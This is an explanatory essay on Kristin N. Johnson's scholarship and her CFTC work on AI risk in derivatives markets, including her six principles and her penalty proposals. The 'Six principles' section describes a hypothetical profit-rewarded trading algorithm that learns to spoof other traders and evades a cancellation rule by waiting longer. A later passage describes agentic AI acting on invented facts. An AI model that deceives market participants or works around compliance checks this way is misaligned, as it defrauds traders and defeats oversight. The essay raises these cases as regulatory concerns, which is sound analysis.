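# Kristin N. Johnson on AI risks in financial markets

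## Career and scholarship before the CFTC, to 2022

Kristin N. Johnson is an American law professor who studies risk in financial markets. From 2022 to September 2025 she was a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that regulates derivatives. In November 2026 President Trump nominated her to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). At the CFTC she gave speeches on the risks of artificial intelligence in financial markets and proposed two task forces and heavier penalties for its misuse. Those ideas grew out of her academic work on cyberattacks and on biased lending algorithms.

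A derivative is a contract, such as a future, option or swap, whose value depends on the price of something else. A farmer who expects to harvest 5,000 bushels of wheat and worries that prices will fall can sell a futures contract in spring at $6 a bushel. If wheat trades at $5 by harvest, the crop brings in $5,000 less than it would have at $6, but the contract gains about $5,000. Many people who never trade such contracts still use them to set their own prices. In the *Opening Statement of Kristin N. Johnson*, given to a Senate committee after her 2024 nomination to the Treasury, Johnson mentioned the farmers, ranchers and growers who rely on derivatives markets for price discovery, the process by which trading produces a public price. Automated systems now do much of that trading. If one malfunctions, or someone uses one to mislead other traders, the wrong price can reach businesses far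 from the exchange, so a derivatives regulator has reason to care about AI.

The CFTC supervises the exchanges, clearinghouses and firms that handle derivatives, and brings cases over fraud and manipulation. The SEC does comparable work for stocks, bonds and investment advice, and also sets what companies must disclose to investors. The head of FIA, the futures industry's trade association, said Congress meant the CFTC to have "the diverse views of five independent commissioners" (*Johnson announcement could leave CFTC with one commissioner*, 2025). One commissioner can therefore urge a policy but cannot adopt it alone.

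Johnson studied at Georgetown and the University of Michigan Law School, then practiced corporate law and worked as an in-house lawyer at a bank. Beyoud and Lowenkron (2026), in *Trump Nominates Bipartisan Slate of CFTC, SEC Commissioners*, report that she was a vice president at JPMorgan Chase. She then taught at Seton Hall, where she directed a program on regulation and risk management, and later held endowed chairs at Tulane and Emory. Around the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, she proposed reforms to the market for credit derivatives, which are contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults. President Biden nominated her to the CFTC, and the Senate confirmed her in March 2022.

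### Cyberattacks as a danger to the whole system

The crisis had shown how one firm's losses can spread to others, and Johnson came to think the damage from cyberattacks could spread in the same way. Most writing on data breaches at the time dealt with theft and fraud. In *Managing Cyber Risks*, a 2016 essay in the *Georgia Law Review*, Johnson argued that the greater danger was systemic risk, the chance that a single shock sets off a chain of failures. She found no agreed definition of the term and proposed judging a threat by how likely it is and how much damage it would do.

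She quotes a Federal Reserve example of such a chain, in which a bank on a large payment network cannot pay what it owes when accounts are settled. The banks that were counting on its money then cannot meet their own commitments, and the trouble spreads to banks outside the network and to ordinary businesses. Bad loans started such chains in the crisis, but a cyberattack could start one even at a bank whose loans are sound.

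Her most detailed example was the Carbanak attack, which began in late 2013 and hit more than a hundred financial institutions in thirty countries. The hackers posed as colleagues in emails to bank employees and got them to download malicious software. For nearly two years they watched the employees' routines through screenshots and video. Then they impersonated the employees, moved money out of customers' accounts and made cash machines dispense notes on command. She also cited the stock exchange NASDAQ, which confirmed in 2011 that hackers had broken into its computer network. These cases prove that hackers could get in, but not that they could bring the system down, since none of the attacks stopped an exchange or a payment network. Johnson conceded that no attack had yet undermined the national economy and that the fears might be overstated. She based her case for systemic risk on how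 closely financial firms depend on one another and on shared technology.

That dependence also weakens each firm's reason to spend on defense. Economists describe security in a shared network as a weakest-link public good, because attackers come in through the least protected firm and the others suffer too. Suppose better protection costs a bank $10 million, saves it $6 million in expected losses and saves its trading partners $20 million. Buying it leaves the bank $4 million worse off, although the system as a whole gains $16 million. Johnson made a narrower argument about information and did not explicitly make this one about spending. Listed companies compete for investors' money, so they are unlikely to reveal weaknesses in their defenses if the only reward is protecting the public good. Other firms then learn too late about a weakness they may share.

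She reviewed the available remedies with this problem in mind. In December 2015 Congress had passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which lets companies share information about threats with each other and the government without risking antitrust liability, once they have removed personal details. Johnson thought such sharing essential but insufficient, because the scheme is voluntary and a company that receives a warning has no duty to act on it or pass it on. She was more critical of 2011 SEC staff guidance that told listed companies to disclose their cyber risks. She argued that disclosure comes after the event, and that managers risk lawsuits if they say too little and scare off investors if they say too much. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices brokerage firms, had issued more practical but also voluntary guidance, advising firms to encrypt data,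 limit who can reach it, hire outsiders to attack their own systems, and watch vendors whose security may be poor.

Johnson saw the most promise in a framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had drawn up with industry. A firm using it describes its current defenses and the defenses it wants, then makes a plan to close the gap. Senior executives set priorities and decide how much risk the firm will bear. Operations staff assess what an attack would do and report to the executives, who then decide what to change.

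The essay comes closest to setting a duty for boards when Johnson writes that directors and senior managers "must seek out and implement" protective measures without waiting for industry or government. This "must" is advice, since she proposed no new legal duty, minimum security standard or penalty for boards that do nothing, and the NIST framework is voluntary. Her remedy therefore only partly addresses the problem she described. If a bank underspends on security because other firms bear much of the damage, a voluntary framework will help it spend its money better but gives it little reason to spend more.

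### Algorithmic bias and the duties of boards

Boards have a more definite role in Johnson's next work, which is on algorithmic bias. This occurs when an automated decision system treats a group systematically worse than others, whether or not anyone intended it. *Automating the Risk of Bias*, published in the *George Washington Law Review* in 2019, starts from existing corporate law. State law gives a company's board the power to make its decisions, and courts rarely second-guess them. In return, the board must have effective procedures for overseeing risks it knows about. A company that hands decisions to an algorithm risks lawsuits, regulatory trouble and a damaged reputation if the results are biased. Directors therefore already have to monitor that risk, and Johnson suggested that the governance reforms firms adopted after the financial crisis could help them do it.

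Her own remedy was to bring more women into AI development, which she argued should reduce bias in how teams design, train and oversee algorithms. She drew on research on group decisions to argue that mixed teams are better at spotting risks and less prone to overconfidence and confirmation bias.

Both parts of the argument have limits. Directors owe their duty of oversight to the company and its shareholders, so a rejected borrower cannot sue to enforce it, and a board has reason to act only so far as bias costs the firm money. A more varied team may ask better questions about a model, but it will still get a biased result if the data are biased and nobody tests for it.

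### How a model without race can disadvantage a group

Johnson wrote *Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning, and Bias in Finance* with Frank Pasquale and Jennifer Chapman, who were both at the University of Maryland's law school. The article appeared in the *Fordham Law Review* in November 2019. Financial technology ("fintech") companies commonly claimed that automated lending should be fairer than a loan officer because a computer has no prejudices. Johnson, Pasquale and Chapman (2019) replied that automation may only move the discrimination from the bank manager to the programmer or the training data, because people choose, collect and label the data.

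They worried most that a model could learn to discriminate without a prejudiced programmer. Engineers train a machine-learning model on past cases, and the model adjusts its internal rules until its predictions match the known outcomes. Those rules can use any pattern in the data, including ones no person would think of. The model may therefore rely on a proxy, a neutral-looking attribute that tracks race or sex closely enough to stand in for it. The authors warned that this can happen even when developers have expressly programmed the model not to discriminate on that trait.

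Here is an example with invented numbers. Two groups, A and B, each contain 1,000 loan applicants. The lender's files do not record race, but they include ZIP codes, which show whether each applicant lives in the north or the south of a city. After decades of segregation, 800 members of group A live in the north and 200 in the south. The reverse is true for group B. In the lender's records, 95 percent of northern borrowers and 88 percent of southern borrowers repaid, partly because earlier lenders had charged southerners more. The lender trains a model on these records and approves anyone whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 90 percent.

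As a result, the lender approves everyone in the north and no one in the south, or 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B. Yet the groups differ little in credit risk. If the past rates hold, 936 members of group A and 894 of group B would repay. The lender turns away 176 of those good borrowers in group A and 704 in group B.

Deleting the ZIP code barely helps. Suppose the lender buys shopping data instead, and in both groups 90 percent of southerners but only 10 percent of northerners use a certain discount store. Suppose also that shopping is linked to repayment only through where people live. The repayment rate was 88.7 percent among the store's customers and 94.3 percent among everyone else, so the lender now refuses the store's customers.

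| Data in the model | Approved, group A | Approved, group B | Good borrowers refused, group A | Good borrowers refused, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZIP code | 80% | 20% | 19% | 79% |
| Shopping only | 74% | 26% | 25% | 73% |

American discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people worse because of a protected trait such as race, from disparate impact, which means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group more without good enough reason. The lender has a strong defense against a charge of disparate treatment, since race played no part in its decisions. Against a charge of disparate impact, it will answer that ZIP codes predict repayment, which is true in these records. The remaining question is whether another model could predict repayment as well while excluding fewer people.

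Johnson and colleagues took their real example from outside lending. In 2016, journalists found that Amazon's same-day delivery service left out predominantly black ZIP codes. This reminded critics of redlining, the old practice of marking black neighborhoods on maps as bad risks for credit and insurance. The case shows how a service can exclude areas along racial lines, but it is weaker evidence about credit models, and the article does not test any.

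The authors identified inaccurate data as a second problem. A 2004 study by a federation of consumer groups had found mistakes in 79 percent of credit reports, and a quarter of reports had mistakes serious enough to cause a lender to refuse credit. Automated systems built on such files would repeat the errors faster and make them harder to correct.

### Remedies, and the case for more data

Explainability was the remedy scholars and regulators discussed most in 2019, and Johnson and her colleagues supported it. If people can see why a model reached a decision, they can judge whether to trust it, find unsuspected flaws, and adjust it. In the example above, an explanation would show that ZIP codes were causing the refusals, but not that there was a gap between the groups. Finding that gap requires comparing results by race, and federal rules have generally barred lenders from asking applicants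 about race, except in mortgage lending. Johnson and her colleagues also wanted government to steer lending technology toward forms that regulators can supervise, because enforcement after the fact comes too late for people a lender has already refused.

Much of the article concerns who would do the supervising. In July 2018 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which charters national banks, announced that fintech companies could apply for national charters even if they took no deposits. Chartered companies could avoid many state rules, including caps on interest rates. New York's financial regulator sued, and in 2019 a federal court let the core of its case go forward. Johnson and colleagues sided with the states. They wanted state and federal regulators to agree on a minimum standard for lending algorithms, while each state could set stricter rules and keep enforcing its own consumer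 protection laws. They feared that federal agencies might otherwise relax the rules on disparate impact.

Their most far-reaching proposal was a formal rule to limit, and in some instances ban, the use of algorithms in consumer credit. They did not say which loans or models the ban would cover, or how a regulator should decide. This omission matters because they accepted in the same article that advanced models predict default better than older methods, and lenders would lose that accuracy under a broad ban.

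It could also hurt the people the authors wanted to protect. About 33 million American households had no bank account or relied partly on services outside the banking system, and many people have too little credit history for a conventional score. Lenders had begun to judge such applicants on "alternative data". The law firm Orrick's summary, *House Fintech Task Force holds hearing on alternative data* (2019), lists utility payments, shopping habits, education or occupation, and social network connections.

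Johnson testified at that hearing on July 25, 2019. The witness list in the House Financial Services Committee's *Examining the Use of Alternative Data in Underwriting and Credit Scoring* (2019) also includes a consumer lawyer, a technology researcher and an official of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Johnson later described her message to Congress as the need for "responsible innovation". Two witnesses from advocacy groups saw benefits in alternative data. In *Examining the Use of Alternative Data in Underwriting and Credit Scoring*, Rieke testified for the nonprofit Upturn that some nontraditional data can help underserved consumers get credit. The National Consumer Law Center (2019) thought millions of people might benefit, depending on which data lenders used, for what purpose, how accurate it was and how unevenly its effects fell.

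The invented city shows why the kind of data matters. Suppose the lender has two years of utility bills as well as the ZIP codes. In each group, 80 percent of southerners pay their bills on time, and 96 percent of those people would repay a loan, compared with 56 percent of the others. The average repayment rate in the south is still 88 percent, but the lender can now identify the reliable payers. If it approves them and, as before, everyone in the north, approvals reach 96 percent in group A and 84 percent in group B. The gap shrinks from 60 points to 12 without the lender lowering its standard. Utility bills help group B because they carry information about the individual, while shopping data did almost nothing for the group because it only repeated where people lived.

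Johnson and colleagues had a good answer to the argument from access, however, because approval rates leave out the price of the loan. A borrower who pays $30 to borrow $200 for two weeks is paying almost 400 percent a year. Through interest and fees, a lender can earn more from customers who pay late than from those who pay on time, so a better model may help it find people to exploit. Johnson and colleagues called this "predatory inclusion". They accepted that AI might bring more people into the credit market on fair terms, but thought this unlikely unless regulators could supervise the algorithms effectively.

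In December 2018 the GAO recommended that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the banking agencies tell fintech lenders in writing how to use alternative data appropriately, and the agencies agreed. The CFTC was not among them because it has no authority over consumer lending. Johnson therefore could not act on her proposals for credit algorithms after she joined the CFTC in 2022, but she continued to raise concerns about bias and privacy in her speeches.

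## Johnson's account of AI risk in derivatives markets, 2022 to 2025

At the CFTC, Johnson sponsored the Market Risk Advisory Committee (MRAC), a group of outside experts that advises on risks to the stability of derivatives markets. Its members come from exchanges, clearinghouses, trading firms, universities and other regulators. They can recommend rules, which only the Commission can adopt. Through the committee, Johnson returned to a concern from her 2016 essay that a cyberattack on one firm could spread to many others.

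### The attack on ION

ION Cleared Derivatives, part of a Dublin-based software company, processed and settled trades for many derivatives brokers. On January 31, 2023, it announced a "cybersecurity event". This was a ransomware attack, according to CFTC minutes. In such attacks, hackers typically lock a victim's data and demand payment. Finextra, a financial technology news site, reported that 42 clients were affected. These clients had to process trades by hand and use spreadsheets to calculate margin, the collateral that traders post against losses.

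Johnson called a public meeting of the MRAC on March 8. In her *Opening Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson* (2023), she asked whether the CFTC's cyber rules were strong enough for a market in which a few suppliers serve many firms, and who checks that those suppliers comply. The CFTC had no direct authority over ION, which supplied regulated firms but was not registered itself. The attack was closer than her earlier examples to the chain of failures she had described in 2016, because trouble at one company disrupted dozens of others. It did not become a systemic crisis, because the brokers kept processing trades, though slowly.

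The CFTC responded through the firms it does regulate, unanimously proposing in December 2023 that futures brokers and large swap dealers adopt programs for information security, supplier risk and emergencies. The proposal did not cover clearinghouses, which stand between buyer and seller and guarantee their trades. A year later, an MRAC subcommittee tried to fill that gap, as Johnson reported in a second *Opening Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson* (2024). The subcommittee recommended that clearinghouses vet suppliers before signing a contract, identify the critical ones, monitor them and plan how to replace them. In July 2025 Johnson still described the Commission's rule as a proposal.

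### The Cohen Lecture and the Request for Comment

In the *Manuel F. Cohen Endowed Lecture by Commissioner Kristin Johnson* (2023), given at George Washington University's law school on October 12, Johnson said AI could improve pricing models and speed up the settlement of trades. She also saw uses for it in the CFTC's own data. The agency collects traders' positions at the end of each day, every executed trade, and every message that changes an exchange's list of open orders. Those messages are essential for detecting spoofing, in which traders mislead others by placing orders they intend to cancel before execution, because canceled orders don't appear in the record of executed trades.

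Regulators' tools can go wrong too. Johnson noted that the SEC had to guard against training its software on the biased judgments of former employees, the same problem she had earlier described in lending. She argued that nobody can hold a firm accountable for a system whose workings are hidden. She wanted rigorous evaluation of AI at the largest institutions and in services for vulnerable consumers, but did not yet say what an evaluator should look for.

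CFTC staff began collecting evidence on January 25, 2024, with a 20-question Request for Comment. They asked how to define AI and distinguish it from older automated trading. They also asked how firms used AI, who built their models, how they dealt with biased data and cyber threats, and whether AI might make the rules against fraud and manipulation harder to enforce. Responses were voluntary, and staff planned to use them to judge whether new guidance or rules were necessary.

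Staff from several divisions drafted the Request. In her *Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson Statement on the CFTC RFC on AI* (2024), Johnson thanked them for adopting many of her office's suggestions. She welcomed the more detailed questions about outside suppliers and the added ones on bias, explainability, manipulation and harm to competition. Most of these topics reappeared a month later in her framework.

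Both industry and its critics replied. FIA responded jointly with the exchange operators CME and ICE. The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, a nonprofit, sent a letter titled *Request for Comment on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Part of it restored points that a CFTC technology subcommittee had cut or shortened in the subcommittee's AI paper.

### Six principles for trading technology

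Johnson presented her framework of six principles to the New York City Bar Association on February 23, 2024 (*Speech of Commissioner Kristin Johnson*, 2024). She offered them as the beginning of an outline and invited the public to improve them. She wanted them to cover any trading technology, whether or not it used AI.

**Intelligibility.** Johnson asked whether people at a firm can understand, explain and replicate the trades its technology produces. They would need to know what information goes into a model and how the model turns it into an order. Otherwise, when the model suddenly starts selling, they cannot tell whether it has reacted to real news or to a faulty price feed, so they do not know whether to switch it off.

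In Johnson's account, a firm should be able to explain how it manages the risks of its own technology. She also asked whether that technology could endanger the wider market, alone or combined with similar systems elsewhere. Her example was the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when major stock indices and the futures based on them fell 5 to 6 percent within minutes and then rebounded.

The CFTC and SEC first traced the crash to a program selling 75,000 stock index futures, worth about $4.1 billion, for a single investor. Their staff concluded that executing a large order automatically can cause extreme price moves, and that the interaction between this automated execution and other trading algorithms can quickly reduce a market's liquidity, the supply of willing buyers and sellers.

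In an invented example, a program must sell one-tenth of the volume traded in the previous minute. If 20,000 contracts trade in one minute, it sells 2,000 in the next. Other firms' programs buy them and, as the price slips, quickly resell them to one another. Volume rises to 60,000 contracts a minute, so the first program now sells 6,000 a minute, although hardly any new investors want to buy. Every program is following its instructions, and each firm could have tested its own without finding a fault.

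In 2015 the Justice Department and the CFTC added another cause when they found that Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, had used an algorithm to flood the same futures market with sell orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016. The two explanations are compatible, since fake orders can push down a market that a large real order has already weakened. The crash is good evidence that automated trading can destabilize prices, but it is little evidence about AI that learns, because neither explanation depends on a program that learned. It therefore supports Johnson's decision to cover all trading technology more than it supports a special rule for AI.

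Johnson's other main example, about compliance, did involve learning. She imagined a trading algorithm that finds a correlation between spoofing and higher returns, and asked what would stop it from spoofing.

Suppose a program has to buy 100 oil contracts of 1,000 barrels each, with oil at $80 a barrel. In one trial it buys them at that price. In another it first offers 2,000 contracts for sale just above the market price. Other traders expect heavy selling, and the price slips to $79.90. The program then buys its 100 contracts, cancels the sell order and saves $10,000. If its training rewards profit, it will repeat this sequence more often. It can therefore learn to deceive other traders without being told to and without having a concept of deception.

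A firm might block the program from canceling large orders within one second, but the program could then learn to wait two seconds. A better safeguard would penalize the whole spoofing pattern during training, while compliance staff watch for it in live trading. Johnson did not prescribe a safeguard. She extended the concern to "banging the close", or trading heavily at the end of a session to move the closing price, and to trading ahead of a customer's order. Her spoofing example was hypothetical, and she cited no algorithm that had taught itself to spoof. The example also raises the problem of proving intent, which she discussed when she argued for heavier penalties.

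Johnson asked whether managers understand the technology well enough to supervise it. An executive who doesn't understand a model may approve it because its returns look good, without seeing the risks involved in earning them.

**Market responsibility.** Critical technology may become so expensive or hard to obtain that one or a few firms dominate trading. Competitors could then drop out, leaving the market dependent on the few that remain.

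The principle of notice and explainability mainly concerns self-regulatory organizations, the exchanges and industry bodies that the law requires to police their own members. They may use AI to monitor members, make enforcement decisions or set margin. Johnson asked whether the people affected would know that AI was used and understand the reasons for the decisions. A broker whose margin requirement doubles overnight has to raise the cash, but without an explanation it cannot tell whether it has taken too much risk or the model has made a mistake.

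### The subcommittee's work plan

The six principles had no legal force, but Johnson hoped to develop them with the MRAC's Future of Finance Subcommittee, which held a public meeting on AI in March 2024. Gary Kalbaugh, a lawyer at the bank ING, presented the subcommittee's work plan to the full committee on April 9.

The CFTC's published plan had two parts. First, the subcommittee would design a survey of how CFTC-registered firms used AI and controlled its risks, and decide whether to recommend making the survey mandatory. Johnson wanted to add questions about AI to the questionnaire the agency already used in its annual systems examinations. Second, the subcommittee would look for gaps in existing rules. It might recommend that firms explain the main features and risks of their models, including those they buy from suppliers; test the models for security, bias and consistent output; or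 put named managers in charge of them. Kalbaugh said leaving the rules unchanged was also an option.

Accounts differ on whether the MRAC approved the plan. The CFTC's agenda, *Market Risk Advisory Committee (MRAC)* (2024), had set aside five minutes for a vote. Two weeks later, in her *Opening Remarks of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson at FIA L&C Panel* (2024), Johnson said the MRAC had voted to approve it. The CFTC's transcript (2024) contains no such vote. The chair ended the discussion by saying that the subcommittee would keep developing the plan and report back. Johnson's *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson* (2024) of May 2 fits the transcript better, since she described a plan that the subcommittee had approved and presented to the MRAC.

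The plan seems to have produced little. When the MRAC met in December 2024, its members received reports on trading in government bonds, clearinghouses' suppliers and the identification of account holders. A Treasury official spoke about AI, but the subcommittee presented no survey or recommendations on it. CFTC staff had issued an advisory on AI the week before the meeting. In July 2025 Johnson was still "looking forward to exploring" her principles. Another advisory group, a technology subcommittee, had already published an AI report with five recommendations on May 2, 2024, according to Buckley's *CFTC subcommittee issues report on responsible AI use* (2024).

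### Principles or detailed rules

Johnson preferred principles for two main reasons. In the Bar Association speech, she argued that regulators cannot predict future technology, so a framework for machine-learning trading alone would be too narrow. In the May 2 statement, she added that derivatives law already relies on principles. The Commodity Exchange Act sets broad requirements for exchanges and clearinghouses, and they can generally decide how to comply unless the CFTC adopts a more detailed rule. Clearinghouses and swap dealers must already have risk-management programs, which may cover some AI risks.

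The spoofing algorithm suggests another reason. A program can learn to evade a ban on canceling orders within one second by waiting two seconds, but a general ban on misleading orders still applies.

Industry representatives also favored principles, but many hoped to avoid new requirements. At the April meeting, committee member Jennifer Han said that firms had used machine learning for 30 or 40 years and had surely been managing its risks. She wanted the subcommittee to check first whether existing rules were enough, because she thought writing a new rule for every technology would be burdensome. Kalbaugh answered that models learning with little or no human supervision are newer to finance and might justify separate treatment.

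Stephen Berger, another member, objected to the plan's breadth. A footnote indicated that most of the plan's conclusions would apply whether or not a technology used AI. He warned against copying another regulator's proposal, whose definition of covered technology included "just using math in the investment process". His criticism also applied to Johnson's approach, since she had deliberately included all trading technology.

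In a passage Johnson quoted, FIA, CME and ICE urged the CFTC to consider AI "within the context of a particular use case, not the technology as a whole". A language model that corrects the grammar in a letter needs less supervision than the same model setting margin. Regulators could apply Johnson's principles in this way by demanding more where an error would do more harm.

A more serious weakness of her framework is its lack of thresholds. Johnson did not say how much a manager must understand, how similar two firms' models may be, or how much of a market a few firms may control. Two examiners could reach opposite conclusions about the same firm, and the firm could not predict which one it would face. Regulators often settle such questions later through guidance and enforcement, but the CFTC would first have had to adopt the principles.

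A single firm also cannot answer some of the questions, such as whether its competitors have bought the same model it uses. If they have, all of them might sell at once, even if each manages its own risks carefully. Only someone who can question all the firms can find out whether they share a model, so the survey was essential to the framework.

### New risks and benefits, 2024 to 2025

On May 3, 2024, Johnson extended her account of AI to decentralized finance, in which software on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, can carry out trades without a conventional broker. She had already described the legal difficulty of regulating such projects in the Cohen Lecture. The CFTC had brought five cases in a year against them for failing to register, and the defendants included software that supposedly had no owner or operator. Johnson rejected the supposed lack of an owner or operator as a defense,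 but it is a problem for her framework, because the oversight principle assumes that a firm has managers who can supervise its technology.

In July 2025, Johnson again added to her list of risks. In *Remarks Of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson At George Washington University* (2025), she mentioned hallucination, the limits of synthetic data and data leakage as topics for discussion, but did not explain how each might harm derivatives markets. A language model that hallucinates, or makes things up, could, for example, describe a nonexistent trade in a compliance report. Synthetic data are artificial records that developers use in place of real ones, and a model trained on them may be unprepared for a crash if they contain none. Leaked data could reveal a customer's positions to rivals, who could trade against the customer. Johnson also raised agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series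 of steps on their own. Such a system could place a real order based on an invented fact before anyone noticed the error.

In the same speech, Johnson was largely positive about AI in compliance. Banks have long struggled with anti-money-laundering software that flags too many innocent payments, and she said machine learning had greatly reduced these false alarms. Firms also used AI to check payments against sanctions and search employees' messages for signs of misconduct, while regulators used it to find inconsistencies in the data firms submit.

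She gave more examples in London on July 14, in *Opening Remarks Of CFTC Commissioner Kristin Johnson* (2025). JPMorgan Chase had saved hundreds of thousands of hours a year by automating the review of credit agreements, and Mastercard used AI to screen 75 billion transactions a year for fraud. Some of this evidence came from the companies' own publicity, and the number of transactions screened is not a measure of how much fraud a system misses. Johnson also warned that many institutions increasingly relied on a few AI models or platforms. If one of them failed, the effects could resemble those of the ION attack.

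In *Statement Of CFTC Commissioner Johnson* (2025), Johnson recounted a case from a discussion that day that shows why better surveillance would be useful. Hackers in Japan had taken over thousands of trading accounts and used them to drive up the prices of thinly traded assets they already owned, then sold their own holdings at a profit. Emptying the accounts would probably have set off fraud alarms. The scheme involved more than $700 million. Each account's trades might have looked ordinary, so investigators would have needed to find the pattern across all of them, a task well suited to machine learning.

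The participants also saw a continuing tension between how well a model performs and how well people can explain it. Johnson thought firms were right to be reluctant to use generative AI where they needed high reliability or a clear explanation.

Her principles can therefore conflict. Suppose a clearinghouse wants its margin to cover losses on 99 days out of 100. A simple formula that its staff can explain falls short on three days, while a complex model that they cannot explain falls short on only one. The clearinghouse should use the complex model under her risk principle, but the formula under her intelligibility principle.

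Regulators could resolve part of the conflict by separating the ability to replicate a result from the ability to explain it. A firm that saves the model, its inputs and its random settings can usually reproduce a decision without knowing why the model made it. Regulators could accept these records, along with tests under extreme conditions, for some uses and require a full explanation for others. Johnson's principles would allow this, but she did not say how much accuracy a firm should give up for a model it can explain.

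## The proposals for heavier penalties and two task forces, 2024 to 2025

In the Cohen Lecture and again in her Bar Association speech, *Building A Regulatory Framework for AI in Financial Markets* (2024), Johnson described a voice-cloning fraud from a few years before she proposed heavier penalties. Fraudsters phoned the Hong Kong branch manager of a Japanese company, using a clone of the voice of the parent company's director, and told him to transfer $35 million for an acquisition. The manager often spoke to the director by phone and recognized his voice, and emails seemed to confirm the deal, so he sent the money.

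She also warned of synthetic fraud, in which criminals mix accurate details about real bank customers or loan applicants with invented ones. A real name and tax number may satisfy a bank's checks, for example, while an invented phone number sends the bank's calls to the criminal. In her May 2 statement, *Articulating an Agenda for Regulating AI* (2024), she cited a Treasury report that found this kind of fraud growing faster. According to the report, generative AI would make such schemes cheaper, simpler and quicker.

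Neither example came from the derivatives markets, but the same methods could work there. A caller imitating a customer's voice could ask a broker to send the customer's margin to a new account. Fake images can also move prices. In May 2023, an AI-generated picture of a terrorist attack that never happened briefly sent markets down, according to the consulting firm ML Strategies (2024).

### Fraud with AI and false claims about AI

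AI-enabled fraud is fraud carried out with AI tools, such as a cloned voice. It differs from fraud based on false claims about AI, such as selling shares in an "AI trading fund" that uses no AI.

In December 2023, in a case brought by the CFTC, a federal court ordered an unregistered trading adviser, its manager and a fund to pay more than $2.8 million over a foreign exchange scheme. The complaint alleged that they had misled customers about their use of AI. Johnson cited the case a year later in her *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson on Future-Proofing Financial Markets* (2024), where she wrote that criminals were using AI to develop more sophisticated threats. The case is weak evidence for that claim, since people who don't use AI can still say they do.

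Johnson cited no CFTC case of AI-enabled fraud in her 2024 speeches on the penalty proposal. In March 2024, ML Strategies wrote that nobody had yet faced a case for AI-assisted market manipulation. The closest CFTC example is the Flash Crash case against Navinder Singh Sarao, but his spoofing program only did what he had designed it to do.

### Proof of intent

Johnson expected AI to make fraud and manipulation harder to prove as well as detect. She set out the law in *Futureproofing Financial Markets*, her remarks to an industry conference on April 25, 2024. Under Rule 180.1, which Congress's reforms after the financial crisis made possible, the CFTC must show that a defendant acted intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness means departing so far from ordinary care that it is very difficult to believe the defendant did not know what he was doing. An older kind of manipulation claim requires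 the agency to prove more, including that the defendant could influence prices, caused an artificial price, and specifically intended to cause it.

Sarao had put his intentions in writing, asking his programmers for changes that would help him move the market and saying in an email that he wanted to "spoof" it down when he had bet on a fall. If a program learned to spoof by itself, as in Johnson's hypothetical, there would be no such email. Johnson quoted the legal scholar Michael Barr, the computer scientist Michael Wellman and their coauthors, who pointed out that such an algorithm has no mental state that a court could attribute directly to its designer.

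The recklessness standard partly closes this gap. If a firm's tests showed the program placing and canceling huge orders and a manager used it anyway, the CFTC could argue that the manager must have known what it would do. If the firm never tested the program, the agency would have to prove that failing to test it was reckless.

Voice cloning presents a different difficulty, which is that investigators may never identify the culprit. The intent to deceive is clear when someone imitates a director to obtain $35 million.

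### What Johnson proposed

In the Bar Association speech, Johnson called on the Commission to "consider introducing heightened penalties" for people who intentionally use AI for fraud, market manipulation or evasion of CFTC rules. She said such conduct may "in certain circumstances" warrant a heightened civil monetary penalty, a fine that a regulator or court imposes without a criminal conviction. She did not list the circumstances or suggest an amount or a multiplier.

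She also did not say what would count as using AI. Earlier in the speech she had quoted the federal definition, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people. If the penalty used that definition, it could apply to Sarao's order-placing program and to a fraudster who used a chatbot to correct his spelling. It would probably not apply to a firm whose program learned to spoof on its own, because the firm would not have intended to use AI to spoof.

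The legal form of the proposal also varied. In February 2024 Johnson spoke of adopting a regulation, and in December she asked for a "formal policy". A penalty regulation would normally require a published proposal, public comment and a Commission vote. A policy could be simpler, such as an instruction to enforcement staff to treat the use of AI as a reason to recommend a higher penalty. In July 2025 she returned to her original wording, saying that AI-related violations may warrant higher penalties, according to Orrick's *CFTC Commissioner discusses AI in financial services* (2025).

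Johnson made her fullest legal argument in the May statement. The Commodity Exchange Act requires penalties to relate to the gravity of the offense. Under the CFTC's enforcement manual, gravity is the primary consideration, and staff are to consider the consequences of a violation, including its effect on customers and market integrity. Johnson reasoned that AI can make an offense graver by increasing its scope, sophistication or potential damage. She also cited the enforcement division's October 2023 advisory, which called for penalties high enough that companies do not treat them as a cost of doing business. These sources support a higher penalty in a particular case, and staff could already recommend one, so a new policy would mainly add consistency and a public warning.

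### How far the CFTC could raise a penalty

Congress sets the maximum penalty, and no CFTC policy or regulation can exceed it. For each violation, the maximum is the greater of a fixed sum and three times the defendant's gain. The CFTC's *Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties for Inflation* gives this formula for cases in federal court, where a judge decides the amount. A similar formula applies when the Commission imposes a penalty in an administrative case.

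The agency normally raises the fixed sums every year. According to the CFTC's *Annual Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties To Reflect Inflation* (2025), they are now $1,487,712 for manipulation or attempted manipulation and $227,220 for other violations in federal court. In administrative cases the sum for other violations is $206,244, although exchanges and other registered entities face up to $1,136,100. There is no minimum. Johnson voted for the 2025 increase with the rest of the Commission, but it was a routine update unrelated to AI. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, Vought (2026), the White House budget director, explained that the figures did not change in 2026 because a government shutdown had left officials without the price data for October 2025.

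The invented cases below each involve a single violation and a lawsuit in federal court.

| Case | Gain | Triple the gain | Fixed maximum | Highest lawful penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud with a cloned voice | $20,000 | $60,000 | $227,220 | $227,220 |
| Manipulation with a trading program | $10 million | $30 million | $1,487,712 | $30 million |
| Manipulation with a fake news image | $100,000 | $300,000 | $1,487,712 | $1,487,712 |

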